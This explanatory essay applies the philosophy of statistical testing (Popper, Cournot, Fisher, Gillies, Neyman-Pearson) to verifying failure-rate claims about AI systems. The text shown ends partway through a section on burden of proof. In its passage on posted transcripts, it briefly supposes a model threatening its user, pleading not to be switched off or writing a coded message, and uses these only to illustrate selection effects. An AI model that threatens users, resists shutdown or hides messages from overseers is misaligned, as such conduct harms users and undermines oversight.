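# Verifying and Falsifying Probabilistic Claims About AI System Behaviour

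## What a probabilistic claim about an AI system says

A probabilistic claim about an AI system gives the probability that the system shows a certain behaviour under stated conditions, or a limit on that probability. An example is "This model gives out a private person's home address in at most 1 run in 1,000." A run is one execution of the system on one input, and a person or program scores whether the run failed. The failure rate is the probability that a run fails. Such claims matter most for large language models, which can respond to the same request in different ways, and for agents, which developers build by giving these models tools and a task.

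One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no test result can logically refute "the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000". Suppose a tester counts 8 failures in 3,000 runs, where the claim allows for 3 on average. A system that fails at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 still produces 8 failures in about 0.8% of such tests, so the result does not contradict the claim. Even a system that fails half the time has a chance of about 1 in 10⁹⁰³ of getting through 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Only claims of a rate of exactly 0 or exactly 1 can be refuted, because a single failure contradicts the first and a single success contradicts the second. For rates in between, extra runs make results far from the true rate less probable but not impossible.

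In the philosophy of science, to verify a claim is to establish conclusively that it is true, and to falsify it is to establish conclusively that it is false. Evidence that supports a claim without settling it only confirms it. White swans perhaps confirm "all swans are white", but no number of them verifies it. A finite test can neither verify nor falsify, in this strict sense, a claim that a failure rate has a particular value strictly between 0 and 1. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, uses a looser sense. He argues that we are often justified in rejecting a probability statement, because we can control the probability of being wrong when we do so, but that in non-trivial cases we are not justified in accepting one. Karl Popper, who put falsification at the centre of science, also addressed the problem with a rule of method, under which investigators treat a claim as refuted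 when something it makes very improbable occurs.

Engineers use "verification" differently, to mean a proof that a design meets its specification. *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) distinguishes this from testing. Verification uses a model of everything the system can do, so it can prove that every state of the system is safe. Testing observes only some runs, so it can disprove a claim about all runs but cannot prove one. Engineers can also prove that a model of the system meets a probabilistic specification, but the proof applies to the running code only as far as the code matches the model.

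### Where the randomness comes from

A language model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software converts these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(score ÷ T) and draws the next token from them. T is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out when it is high and concentrates them on the best-scoring token when it is low. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. With the same scores, the agent denies the request about 1 time in 50 at temperature 1 and less than 1 time in 1,000 at temperature 0.5. If denial counts as a failure, the claim that the agent fails at most 1 time in 1,000 is false at temperature 1 but true at temperature 0.5.

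The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. If the seed and everything else stay the same, the text repeats exactly. But *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that commercial services seldom guarantee deterministic seeds.

At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Outputs can still vary, even though no token is drawn at random. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the sum, and on many servers that order depends on how many users' requests the machine processes together in one batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports an experiment in which Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman"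 to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team switched to numerical routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Newer measurements point to the same cause. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), processing prompts in batches of four changed the greedy output for 104 of 150 prompts within 128 tokens, while rerunning under unchanged conditions changed 0 of 60. The effect is also erratic. In a small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the output for one prompt changed in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 and 128. Above temperature zero, the rounding shifts the token probabilities themselves. According to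 *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), it mostly shifts those between 0.2 and 0.8 and has a negligible effect near 0 and 1. None of these counts is a failure rate, because a change of wording matters to a claim about behaviour only if the score changes with it. "Queens, New York" and "New York City", for example, are both correct. But because outputs can change in this way, a tester cannot assume that one run per prompt at temperature zero shows what the system will always output for that prompt.

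With agents, the environment is another source of variation. A web page changes, a database row gets a new value, or a request to another program times out, and fixing the random seed can't prevent this. Hydari and Iqbal explain that small differences also grow during a run. One different token can turn an order lookup into an escalation, which returns a different observation and changes the steps that follow.

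The remaining source of randomness is the choice of inputs, which lies outside the system. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the probability of a behaviour for a model that always picks its top-scoring token, so all the randomness comes from drawing the prompt. A deterministic system can therefore have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which means that an input leading to a failure is drawn once in every 1,000 draws on average.

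### What the rate belongs to

A failure rate is incomplete without the conditions under which it was measured, including the prompt and the scoring method. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, the 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark 25 times each. With a short safety instruction before each request, an automated judge counted 46 failures in 7,825 responses, or 0.6%. Scoring the same responses with the benchmark's own rubric gave 102 failures, or 1.3%. Without the safety instruction, the original judge counted 485 failures, or 6.2%. The model was the same throughout, so none of the three percentages can be singled out as its failure rate. The judge's verdicts are also open to dispute, since it agreed with a human scorer on 80% of 200 responses from another benchmark.

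The three figures would not converge with more runs. The statistical model in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats temperature, model and scoring method as fixed parts of the design. More runs average out random variation within a design but do not reduce the differences between designs.

A complete claim specifies the system's version and settings, the scoring rule, and the sampling frame, which is the population of inputs and conditions from which the runs come. It also specifies the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort used to bring out the behaviour, because a rate measured with polite questions is a poor guide to the rate under determined attack. Whether the test conditions resemble those of deployment is a separate question.

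The sampling frame is easy to leave vague, because a set of test questions can be treated as the whole population of interest or as a sample from a larger one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model that separates the two. *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the set and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The same data can give a narrow margin of error for benchmark accuracy and a wide one for generalized accuracy. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while it remains uncertain which would do better across the wider universe.

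### Every prompt sometimes, or some prompts always

Even a complete claim doesn't specify how the failures are distributed over the prompts. A failure rate of 1% could mean that every prompt fails in 1% of its runs (an "even" system) or that 1% of prompts fail every time and the others never do (a "concentrated" system). Let p(x) be the probability that a run on prompt x fails, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the prompt's elicitation probability. The failure rate is the average of p(x) over the sampling frame, and it equals 0.01 in both systems.

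A tester who draws a fresh prompt for every run, and runs it once, cannot tell the two systems apart. Each run has an independent 1% chance of failure, whether the failure comes from the sampling of tokens, as in the even system, or from the choice of prompt, as in the concentrated one. Every possible sequence of failures and successes therefore has the same probability under both systems, and more runs of this kind would not help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) decomposes the variance of a single score into the variance of p(x) between prompts plus the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) within prompts. The total is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for both systems, but all of it lies within prompts in the even system and between prompts in the concentrated one. Single runs reveal only the total. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects scores, has the same problem. It uses one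 run per item and rewording, so its estimate of the effect of wording also contains an unknown amount of run-to-run variation.

Running each prompt several times distinguishes the two systems. If a tester runs 1,000 prompts five times each, both systems produce 50 failures on average. In the even system, these failures fall on about 49 different prompts, and practically no prompt fails all five times. In the concentrated system, they fall on about 10 prompts, each of which fails every time. The concentrated system's total also varies more, with a standard deviation of about 16 failures against 7 for the even system, because its 5,000 runs provide only 1,000 independent observations.

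Real systems fall between these extremes, often nearer the concentrated one. Broadwater and Broadwater ran the small model Gemma 3n E4B on 5,694 prompts, five times each in one experiment and 150 times each in another. In both experiments 0.63% of responses were unsafe, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 84 to 290. The longer experiment would have found failures on roughly 3,500 prompts if every prompt failed 0.63% of the time, and on 36 if 0.63% of prompts always failed and the rest never did. So most prompts are close to safe, a few hundred fail occasionally, and five runs per prompt miss most of those few hundred.

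Results on coding tests look even more concentrated. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompt templates. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Pooling such runs as if they were independent gives a margin of error about half the correct width for a claim about new problems, and about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99. The models ran at a low temperature, 0.3, and a higher one would probably produce more variation between runs of the same problem.

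A user who encounters a failure in an even system can usually get past it by asking again. In a concentrated system, a bad prompt fails every time, so asking again doesn't help, and an attacker who finds such a prompt can keep using it.

### What kind of quantity the rate is

On the frequency reading of probability, the failure rate is the value at which the share of failures would settle if runs continued indefinitely under the stated conditions. Nobody can observe that value, so a developer has to estimate it from the share of failures in a finite series of runs.

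On the propensity reading, which Popper held, the rate is a disposition of the system and its conditions together, and it exists even if the system is run only once. Language models suit this reading unusually well in one respect, because for a fixed prompt the software computes the probability of every token, and anyone with access to those numbers can multiply them to get the probability of a particular text. Jones and colleagues relied on such computed probabilities for most of their experiments, because counting very rare outputs takes too many runs. There is no comparable way to compute the probabilities of inputs, such as the propensity of the public to type a dangerous request.

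Mao and Hong (2025), in *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, doubt that the idea of a rate is well founded for AI behaviour. They argue that a probability distribution can model a sufficiently stable process, but that the stable fluctuations behind AI behaviour remain unknown. The objection has some force for an agent that works on a changing internet, or for a service whose operator updates the model without notice, but little for a fixed model run at a fixed temperature on a fixed list of prompts, because the probabilities can then be computed.

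On the degree-of-belief reading, the number is how confident a person is that the next run will fail, so two testers with different information can give different numbers without either being mistaken about the system. Vovk observes that this psychological reading does not connect probabilities with the outcomes of events; one tests it by offering the person bets. A person's degree of belief need not match any failure rate the system could have. Suppose a developer is 99.9% sure that a model never reveals a certain password, and thinks that if she is wrong, the model reveals it every time. Her degree of belief that the next run will fail is 1 in 1,000, but the only failure rates she considers possible are 0 and 1, and a single run would show which of the two is right.

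### The vocabulary of testing and a running example

The null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless a test rejects it. Before the test, statisticians choose a rule for which results lead to rejection. The rule's false rejection rate is the probability of rejecting the claim when it is true, and its power is the probability of rejecting the claim when it is false in a specified way.

Both follow from the binomial distribution. If n runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The last two factors give the probability that k particular runs fail and the others do not, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick those k runs. The formula applies when the tester draws every prompt at random from the sampling frame and runs it once, and the system does not change during the test. It then holds whether the system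 is even or concentrated. If the tester runs each prompt several times, the formula generally does not hold.

In a test of 3,000 such runs, the null hypothesis is the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Three possible results are 0, 3 and 8 failures. The probabilities below are for a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the highest the claim allows.

| Failures in 3,000 runs | Probability of exactly this number | Probability of this number or more |
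|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 22.4% | 57.7% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Suppose the tester rejects the claim after 8 or more failures. The false rejection rate is then 1.2% for a system at the limit, and lower for any system with a smaller failure rate. The power depends on how far the true failure rate is above the limit. The tester would reject the claim in 68% of tests if the true rate is 3 in 1,000, but in only 26% if it is 2 in 1,000. The claim is also false for a system that fails 1.01 times in 1,000, but the tester would reject it in barely more than 1.2% of tests.

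## Ruling out what is too improbable: Popper, Cournot, Fisher and Gillies

A tester who sees 8 failures in 3,000 runs may reject the claim that the system fails at most 1 time in 1,000, but the result does not logically refute the claim, because a system that meets it will occasionally fail that often. The classic defence of rejecting the claim anyway is that people can connect probabilities with the world only by assuming that some very improbable events will not happen. Someone who refuses to assume this can maintain any claim about the failure rate, whatever the system does.

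### Popper's decision

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934), Popper required a scientific theory to rule out some possible observation. Probability statements do not rule out any, and he conceded that this looked like "an almost insuperable objection" to his account. Waiting for an improbable series of results to recur does not help, because several such series in a row form one longer improbable series, which also has a probability above zero.

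Physicists nevertheless reject probability hypotheses, and usually know when to. Popper concluded that they make a methodological decision to rule out highly improbable events, and he called the result practical falsification. He then asked what justifies this decision and how improbable an event must be to be ruled out.

Popper justified the decision by describing what happens without it. Suppose that particles move at random. There is a minute probability that they all happen to move as the law of gravity requires for some period, and if the world lasts long enough, such a period is almost certain to occur. Someone could therefore "explain" gravity, or any other regularity, as a long series of accidents. Popper dismissed these explanations as metaphysics because they would fit any observation, and he proposed never to explain reproducible regularities as accumulations of accidents.

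A developer can argue the same way. However many failures a tester finds, the developer can reply that the rate really is 1 in 1,000 and the test was unlucky, as some of the world's many tests are bound to be. The same reply would work equally well for a claimed rate of 1 in a billion. If testers always accept it, the claimed rate no longer affects what anyone should expect from the system. Perhaps the best argument for practical falsification is that people who want to base decisions on a claimed rate need to agree on some results that would make them give it up.

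Popper accepted that improbable events occur. The molecules of a gas might briefly gather in one part of a vessel, but a physicist who saw this could not make it happen again, and so could never rule out a mistake in the observation. Popper regarded a hypothesis as falsified if a deviation from it could be reproduced at will. This criterion suits AI testing because a tester can often repeat the whole test easily. For example, a system that fails at exactly 1 in 1,000 produces 8 or more failures in both of two independent tests of 3,000 runs each only about 1 time in 7,000.

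Popper argued that in physics it hardly matters where we draw the line between probabilities we neglect and those we don't, because the numbers of events are so large. Suppose a system's failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. Over 3 million runs, it has a 5% chance of exceeding about 1.03 failures per 1,000 runs and a 0.1% chance of exceeding about 1.06. A tester therefore rejects the claim at nearly the same observed rate whether she neglects probabilities of 5% or only of 0.1%. With 3,000 runs, she would need 7 failures (2.3 per 1,000) in the first case and 11 (3.7 per 1,000) in the second, so for tests of this size the threshold is a matter of choice. Popper later doubted that his argument extended easily beyond the extreme mass phenomena of physics.

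### Cournot's principle

Several leading mathematicians had already given small probabilities this role. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) traces the history of the principle that a very improbable event singled out in advance will not happen. Jacob Bernoulli treated very high probabilities as practical certainties in a book published in 1713. Antoine-Augustin Cournot, after whom the principle is named, argued in 1843 that a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip but that this is physically impossible because its probability is vanishingly small. Within mathematics, a probability is just a number that obeys certain rules, and Cournot added that probability theory acquires empirical meaning only through this principle.

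The mathematician Maurice Fréchet distinguished a strong and a weak form of the principle. The strong form says that an event of tiny probability, named before a particular trial, will not happen on that trial. The weak form says that such events happen rarely over many trials. Shafer and Vovk (2006) point out in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* that the strong form directly justifies statistical testing. If a probability model gets its empirical meaning only from ruling out certain events, and one of those events happens, the tester can reject the model without any further principle. Under the weak form, she knows that her procedure seldom goes wrong, but she must also assume that this particular test is not one of the exceptions.

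A probability of 1.2% is too large for the strong form. Suppose that testers examine 100 systems, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, using 3,000 runs per system. The chance that at least one system fails 8 or more times is about 70%. This is consistent with the weak form, but applying the strong form to each of the 100 tests would probably produce at least one false prediction.

Émile Borel, who called the principle "the only law of chance", set much stricter limits. He considered a probability of 10⁻⁶ negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. By the human standard, the tester would need to see 15 failures in 3,000 runs to treat the claim as refuted, five times the number expected at the claimed maximum failure rate. She would almost never reject a true claim, but she would miss most false ones. A system that fails 3 times in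 1,000 would reach 15 failures in only about 4% of tests.

Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 book gave probability theory its standard axioms, also accepted the strong form. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (Galvan, 2024) summarises the two links Kolmogorov made between probability and experiment. In a long series of trials, the frequency of an event will almost certainly be close to its probability. In a single trial, an event with a probability close to 1 will almost certainly occur. If a system has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester can therefore expect roughly 1,000 failures in a million runs. If she counts 1 in 1,000 as negligible, she can also expect no failure on the next run.

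Shafer and Vovk observe that even estimating a rate from a long test depends on the strong form, because the tester assumes that what usually happens has happened in this case. Kolmogorov thought this assumption reasonable only if there is some reason to believe that the case has no special features. If a developer runs five tests and publishes the one with the fewest failures, that test has a special feature, because it was chosen for its result, and it no longer supports the usual conclusion.

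Not everyone accepted the principle. The English logician John Venn called it a common mistake to think that a very unlikely thing will not happen, and the German philosopher Johannes von Kries objected that a large deviation from the expected frequency is only as improbable as various other events, such as a long run of successes. Shafer and Vovk suggest that the disagreement with von Kries is partly about words, since both sides go on to act as if the event will not happen. But his comparison raises the question of which improbable events a tester may use.

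### Why the tester must name the event in advance

Suppose a lottery sells a million tickets and ticket 483,112 wins. If the draw was fair, this result had a probability of 1 in a million, which is Borel's limit for the human scale. Nobody concludes that the draw was rigged, because some ticket had to win and every other result would have been just as improbable. Anyone who can choose the event after the draw can "refute" the fairness of any lottery. The result would count as evidence against a fair draw if someone had written down beforehand that the organiser's brother, who held one ticket, would win, and he did.

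Writing down the events that would count against a claim is not enough if the list is too long. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, a prediction that a particular ticket will lose is almost certain to be right, but if someone makes that prediction for every ticket, one will be wrong. The probability that any of the listed events occurs must therefore be small, which is why statisticians calculate the probability of the whole set of results that would lead to rejection.

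The full record of a test raises the same difficulty. If a system fails at exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability that runs 412, 1,730 and 2,655 fail and the rest of 3,000 runs succeed is about 1 in 20 billion, even though 3 is the expected number of failures. Popper pointed out that every exact sequence of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has the same probability, so the complete sequence is useless as evidence about fairness. A tester has to compare the claim with a statistical summary of the record, such as the number of failures.

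Suppose someone posts a transcript in which a model threatens its user. The exact text was extremely improbable. If the tokens had a typical probability of one half, a particular sequence of 500 had a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵¹, far below even Borel's cosmic limit. But dull transcripts of the same length are about as improbable. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes the general point in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* that outcomes described in detail easily have tiny probabilities under a hypothesis without being anomalies for it.

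The probability that a threat appears somewhere among the conversations people examined depends on how many they examined. Suppose the claim is that the model threatens users in at most 1 conversation in a million. If a tester had planned to look for threats in 1,000 conversations and found one, she would have good reason to reject the claim, because the probability of finding a threat would be at most 0.1% if the claim were true. If the threat instead came to light among 10 million conversations with the public, it would give no reason to doubt the claim, because a model that threatens users in 1 conversation in a million would produce about 10 threats in that many conversations.

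When a transcript spreads online, usually nobody knows how many conversations took place or how many other things the model could have written that readers would have found equally alarming. A plea not to be switched off or a message in code might have attracted the same attention. A tester can still use the transcript to decide what to look for. She can define what counts as a threat before she starts new runs, and then count the threats in them.

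### Fisher's significance test

R. A. Fisher turned this kind of reasoning into a routine. Mayo quotes his view that an experiment exists only to give the facts a chance of disproving the null hypothesis. The tester chooses a quantity to compute from the data, here the number of failures, and decides which values would count as more extreme, here the higher ones. After the test she calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. She rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below a threshold she chose beforehand, often 5% or 1%. Fisher's justification was that, when the p-value is this low, either something rare has happened or the hypothesis is false.

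The words "at least as extreme" matter because in a large test every exact result is improbable. If a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 is run 3 million times, the probability of exactly 3,000 failures is only about 0.7%, although no result could agree better with the claim. This probability is slightly lower than that of exactly 8 failures in 3,000 runs.

In the running example, the tester computes p-values for a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, since lower rates make high counts even rarer. The p-value is 3.3% for 7 failures and 1.2% for 8. Either count practically falsifies the claim at a threshold of 5%, but at 1% she would need 9 failures. The verdict depends on the chosen threshold because falsification is treated as a decision. That dependence is a reason to agree on the threshold before anyone knows the count.

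Fisher did not think one significant result could establish a real effect. Mayo cites his remark that an "isolated record" is not enough, and connects it with Popper's requirement that a falsifying deviation be reproducible. On this stricter reading, the 8 failures are a reason to run the test again.

Three failures give a p-value of 57.7%, so the claim survives the test. Popper would call it corroborated, provided that the test was a sincere attempt to refute it. He insisted on this condition, which no formula can express, because it is easy to select statistical evidence that favours a hypothesis. If the 3,000 prompts were harmless questions that no one expected to cause failures, the p-value would be the same but the claim would not be corroborated. A corroborated claim has withstood testing so far, and investigators may keep using it and trying to refute it, but corroboration does not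 make it probable.

Falsificationists disagree about what they may conclude when a hypothesis is not falsified. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (Genin, 2022) contrasts a "negative" version of falsificationism, in which one suspends judgement about any such hypothesis, with a "positive" version, in which one may believe a hypothesis that has passed an appropriate test. After 3 failures, a negative falsificationist has no opinion on whether the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, while a positive falsificationist may believe that it is if the test was demanding enough.

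The claim also survives a result of 0 failures, though under Fisher's test it fares no better than it would after 3. The two results differ in which rival claims they refute. If the failure rate were 2 in 1,000 or more, the probability of 0 failures would be at most 0.25%, whereas the probability of 3 or fewer could be as high as 15%. A tester who had also planned to test this rival claim could reject it after 0 failures but not after 3. A strict falsificationist can argue for a low failure rate only by refuting claims that the rate is high.

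### Gillies's falsifying rule

In *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements*, the philosopher Donald Gillies (1971) tried to state exactly when a tester may treat a probability statement as falsified. Popper praised the result in a note he added to his own book in 1972. In a book on the philosophy of probability, Gillies (1973) regarded probability as an objective quantity like mass or charge. He left the term undefined and used his falsifying rule to connect the mathematics with experiments.

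To apply the rule, a tester first derives from the claim how probable each value of some observable quantity is. She then chooses a set of values as the rejection region. This region must have a small total probability and lie in the tail of the distribution, where each value is improbable compared with the most probable one. The second condition excludes absurd choices that the first would allow, such as a thin slice from the middle of the distribution. If the observed value falls in the rejection region, she regards the claim as falsified.

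For a system at the limit of 1 in 1,000, seeing 8 failures is about one twenty-eighth as probable as seeing 3, and seeing 7 is about one tenth as probable, so 7 or 8 is a natural place for the region to start. The lottery fails the tail condition. All the tickets have the same probability of winning, so the distribution has no tail, and no winning number can falsify the claim that the draw is fair. A sceptic would have to look at some other quantity, such as how often the organiser's relatives win in 100 draws.

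Gillies wanted the claim alone to determine the rejection region. He hoped to test probability statements the way we test "all swans are white", which a black swan refutes without any rival theory about the colour of swans. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory became the standard account of testing, instead chose the region by asking how probable rejection would be if specified alternatives to the claim were true. Genin reports that Gillies objected to this because it artificially restricts the set of alternatives. The objection has considerable force for AI systems. The obvious alternatives to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 are higher rates, with runs still independent of each other. But the operator might also replace the model halfway through the test, or failures might come in bursts when the servers are busy, and a tester can't list every such possibility.

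### Neyman's paradox

In lectures published in 1952, long before Gillies wrote, Neyman raised a difficulty for rules of this kind. Many different rejection regions have a small probability under the claim, so a small probability alone does not determine which one to use. Suppose one tester rejects the claim after 8 or more failures, and another rejects it if there are exactly 3 failures and the last falls on a run whose number is a multiple of 20. For a system at the limit, the first rule leads to rejection in 1.2% of tests and the second in 1.1%. If there are 3 failures, the last on run 2,480, only the second tester rejects the claim, while with 8 failures only the first does. One can divide the possible results into groups with a probability of roughly 1% each, so almost any result will fall into a rejection region that someone could have chosen.

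Gillies's tail condition excludes the second rule, because 3 is the most probable count. But which results lie in the tail can depend on how the tester measures them. Suppose a developer claims that an agent fails at random moments, on average exactly once an hour. One tester records the number of minutes until the first failure, and another divides 60 by that number to get failures per hour. Statisticians compare the results of continuous measurements by their density, which is the probability per unit of the scale. The two scales can rank the same results in opposite orders.

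| Time to first failure | Density on the scale of minutes, as a share of its peak | Density on the scale of failures per hour, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (30 failures per hour) | 97% | 0.2% |
| 200 minutes (0.3 failures per hour) | 4% | 73% |

If both testers reject the claim on the 5% of results with the lowest density, the first rejects it when the agent lasts more than 180 minutes. The second rejects it when the agent fails within about 3 minutes (or lasts more than ten hours, which has a negligible probability). Although the testers have the same claim, data and threshold, a failure after 2 minutes falsifies the claim only for the second, and a failure after 200 minutes falsifies it only for the first.

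Redhead (1974), in *On Neyman's Paradox and the Theory of Statistical Tests*, put the problem in its most extreme form. As Genin describes it, competing conventions may give conflicting verdicts on every sample. In the example, one can stretch the scale around any chosen time, which lowers the density there and moves that time into the tail.

*Resolving Neyman's Paradox* (Albert, 2002) defends statistical falsification. According to Genin, Albert's answer to the paradox is to give up the fiction that observed quantities are continuous. If the log records whole minutes, "200 minutes" has a probability of about 0.06% and "2 minutes" about 1.6%, so the longer time is rarer, and converting the recorded times to failures per hour does not change these probabilities. This deals with relabelling, but which time is rarer then depends on how the instrument rounds. If the log instead recorded failures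 per hour to one decimal place, "0.3" would have a probability of about 3.9% and "30.0" about 0.01%, so the shorter time would be rarer.

Even for failure counts, which are discrete, the results that refute a claim can depend on how the outcomes are described. Suppose a tester uses 3,000 runs to test the claim that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and rejects it on the least probable results, up to a total probability of 10%. If she ranks the counts, 0 failures (4.97%) is slightly less probable than 6 (5.04%), so she rejects the claim on 0 failures or on 7 or more. If she ranks complete records of which runs failed, records with more failures are less probable, so she rejects the claim on 6 or more. A result of 0 failures therefore refutes the claim under the first ranking but is the most probable record under the second. At a threshold of 5%, she rejects the claim on 7 or more failures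 under either ranking.

In practice, the wording of the claim often resolves the conflict. Developers usually claim that a failure rate is at most some value. That claim is true of a system that never fails, so a test that rejects it after 0 failures would always reject a true claim about such a system. Similarly, if the claim is that an agent fails at most once an hour, a long time without a failure cannot count against it. This rules out rejection regions that count unusually few failures against the claim, but not odd ones such as the rule about multiples of 20.

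Redhead's own remark about Popper, which Genin quotes, suggests a more general reply: "Popper demands in science refutability, not refutation". For a claim to be refutable, there must be at least one acceptable convention under which results could count against it. Genin adds that the decision would not be conventional at all if it had a single right answer, and he proves that several different definitions of statistical falsifiability classify the same hypotheses as falsifiable. Testers who disagree about whether 8 failures refute the claim of 1 in 1,000 can therefore agree that it is refutable, and can settle on a region before the next test.

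The reply defends the idea that probabilistic claims are testable, but it doesn't help testers choose the rejection region. Both rules for 3,000 runs rarely reject a true claim, and the testers could have announced either in advance. The second rule is foolish because it performs badly when the claim is false. If the system's true failure rate is 3 in 1,000, a tester who rejects the claim at 8 or more failures will do so in 68% of tests, while one who rejects it when the number of failures is a multiple of 20 will do so in fewer than 1 test in 1,000. But this comparison depends on an alternative failure rate, which Gillies wanted to do without.

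## Controlling errors and testing severely: Neyman, Pearson and Mayo

Gillies's rule limits how often true claims are rejected but not how often false ones survive. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, chose the rejection region by considering both errors. The tester specifies the alternatives she wants to detect, fixes the false rejection rate, and picks the region with the highest power, which is the probability of rejecting the claim when an alternative is true.

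### The most powerful test

Suppose the claim is that a system fails 1 time in 1,000, and the alternative is that it fails 3 times in 1,000. For each possible result x, let P₀(x) be its probability if the claim is true and P₁(x) its probability if the alternative is true. Neyman and Pearson proved that the most powerful region contains the results for which

P₁(x) ÷ P₀(x) ≥ c,

where the tester sets c so that the region has the false rejection rate she chose. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, this result is often called the fundamental lemma of mathematical statistics.

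Each result x in the rejection region adds P₀(x) to the false rejection rate and P₁(x) to the power. Because the false rejection rate is limited, the tester should choose the results with the highest ratio P₁(x)/P₀(x). Suppose she then swaps some of them for results outside the region with the same total P₀. The results she removes have ratios of at least c and the results she adds have ratios below c, so the power falls.

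For a record of n runs with k failures, the ratio is

(p₁ ÷ p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.003, each failure multiplies the ratio by 3 and each success multiplies it by about 0.998. In 3,000 runs, the ratio is 0.07 after 3 failures and 16 after 8. The ratio grows with the number of failures for every alternative above 1 in 1,000, so the best region always has the form "this many failures or more". Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful because the same test is best whichever of the higher rates is true.

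The ratio also doesn't depend on how testers describe their results. Two testers who measured the time to an agent's first failure on different scales disagreed about which times count against the claim of one failure an hour. A change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. If the alternative is three failures an hour, the ratio on either scale is 2.8 for a failure after 2 minutes and 0.004 for one after 200 minutes, so both testers now count early failures against the claim.

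No single test is best when the alternatives lie on both sides of the claim. Suppose the claim is that the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and the tester allows a false rejection rate of at most 5%. To detect higher rates, she should reject the claim at 7 or more failures. That test detects a rate of 3 in 1,000 79% of the time but practically never detects a rate of 1 in 10,000. To detect lower rates, she should reject only at 0 failures, which detects 1 in 10,000 74% of the time but practically never detects 3 in 1,000. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference*, retells a letter in which Neyman told Pearson that he had found a test that rejects the true hypothesis more often than some false ones. Rejecting at 7 or more failures has the same defect, because it rejects the claim 3.3% of the time when the claim is true and almost never when the rate is 1 in 10,000.

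Testers usually compromise by giving each side half of the false rejection rate. With 3,000 runs, no result could then show that the rate is lower than claimed, because even 0 failures has a probability of 5.0% under the claim, more than the 2.5% available on that side.

Gillies's complaint that any list of alternatives is artificially short applies even to claims of the form "at most 1 in 1,000". Counting failures is the best way to detect a higher rate only if the runs are independent. Suppose a system fails 3 times in 3,000 runs, and all three failures occur within ten consecutive runs. Independent failures would fall that close together only about 1 time in 40,000, but a tester who only counts failures would see the number she expected. She could have looked for the shortest stretch of runs containing three failures, but only if she had considered that failures might come in bursts.

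Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, allow tests of this sort, which check the assumptions of a statistical model without a fully specified alternative. A rejection shows that the assumptions fail somehow, but does not establish any particular replacement. They quote the statisticians Cox and Hinkley, who thought that even such a test requires "some idea of the type of departure" it should detect. This seems right, and it weakens Gillies's position. A tester can't work out from the claim alone whether to look at the number of failures or the gaps between them, and whichever she picks, she has some alternative in mind.

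### Who bears the burden of proof

Neyman and Pearson compared the two kinds of error to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger that released criminals pose. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the investigator must decide how to balance them. In practice, testers usually fix a low false rejection rate and accept whatever power results. This protects the null hypothesis much as a court protects the accused, so it matters a great deal which claim is chosen as the null.

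A regulator could presume, until a test shows otherwise, either that a system meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 or that it does not. The table gives the p-values for 3,000 runs under each presumption.

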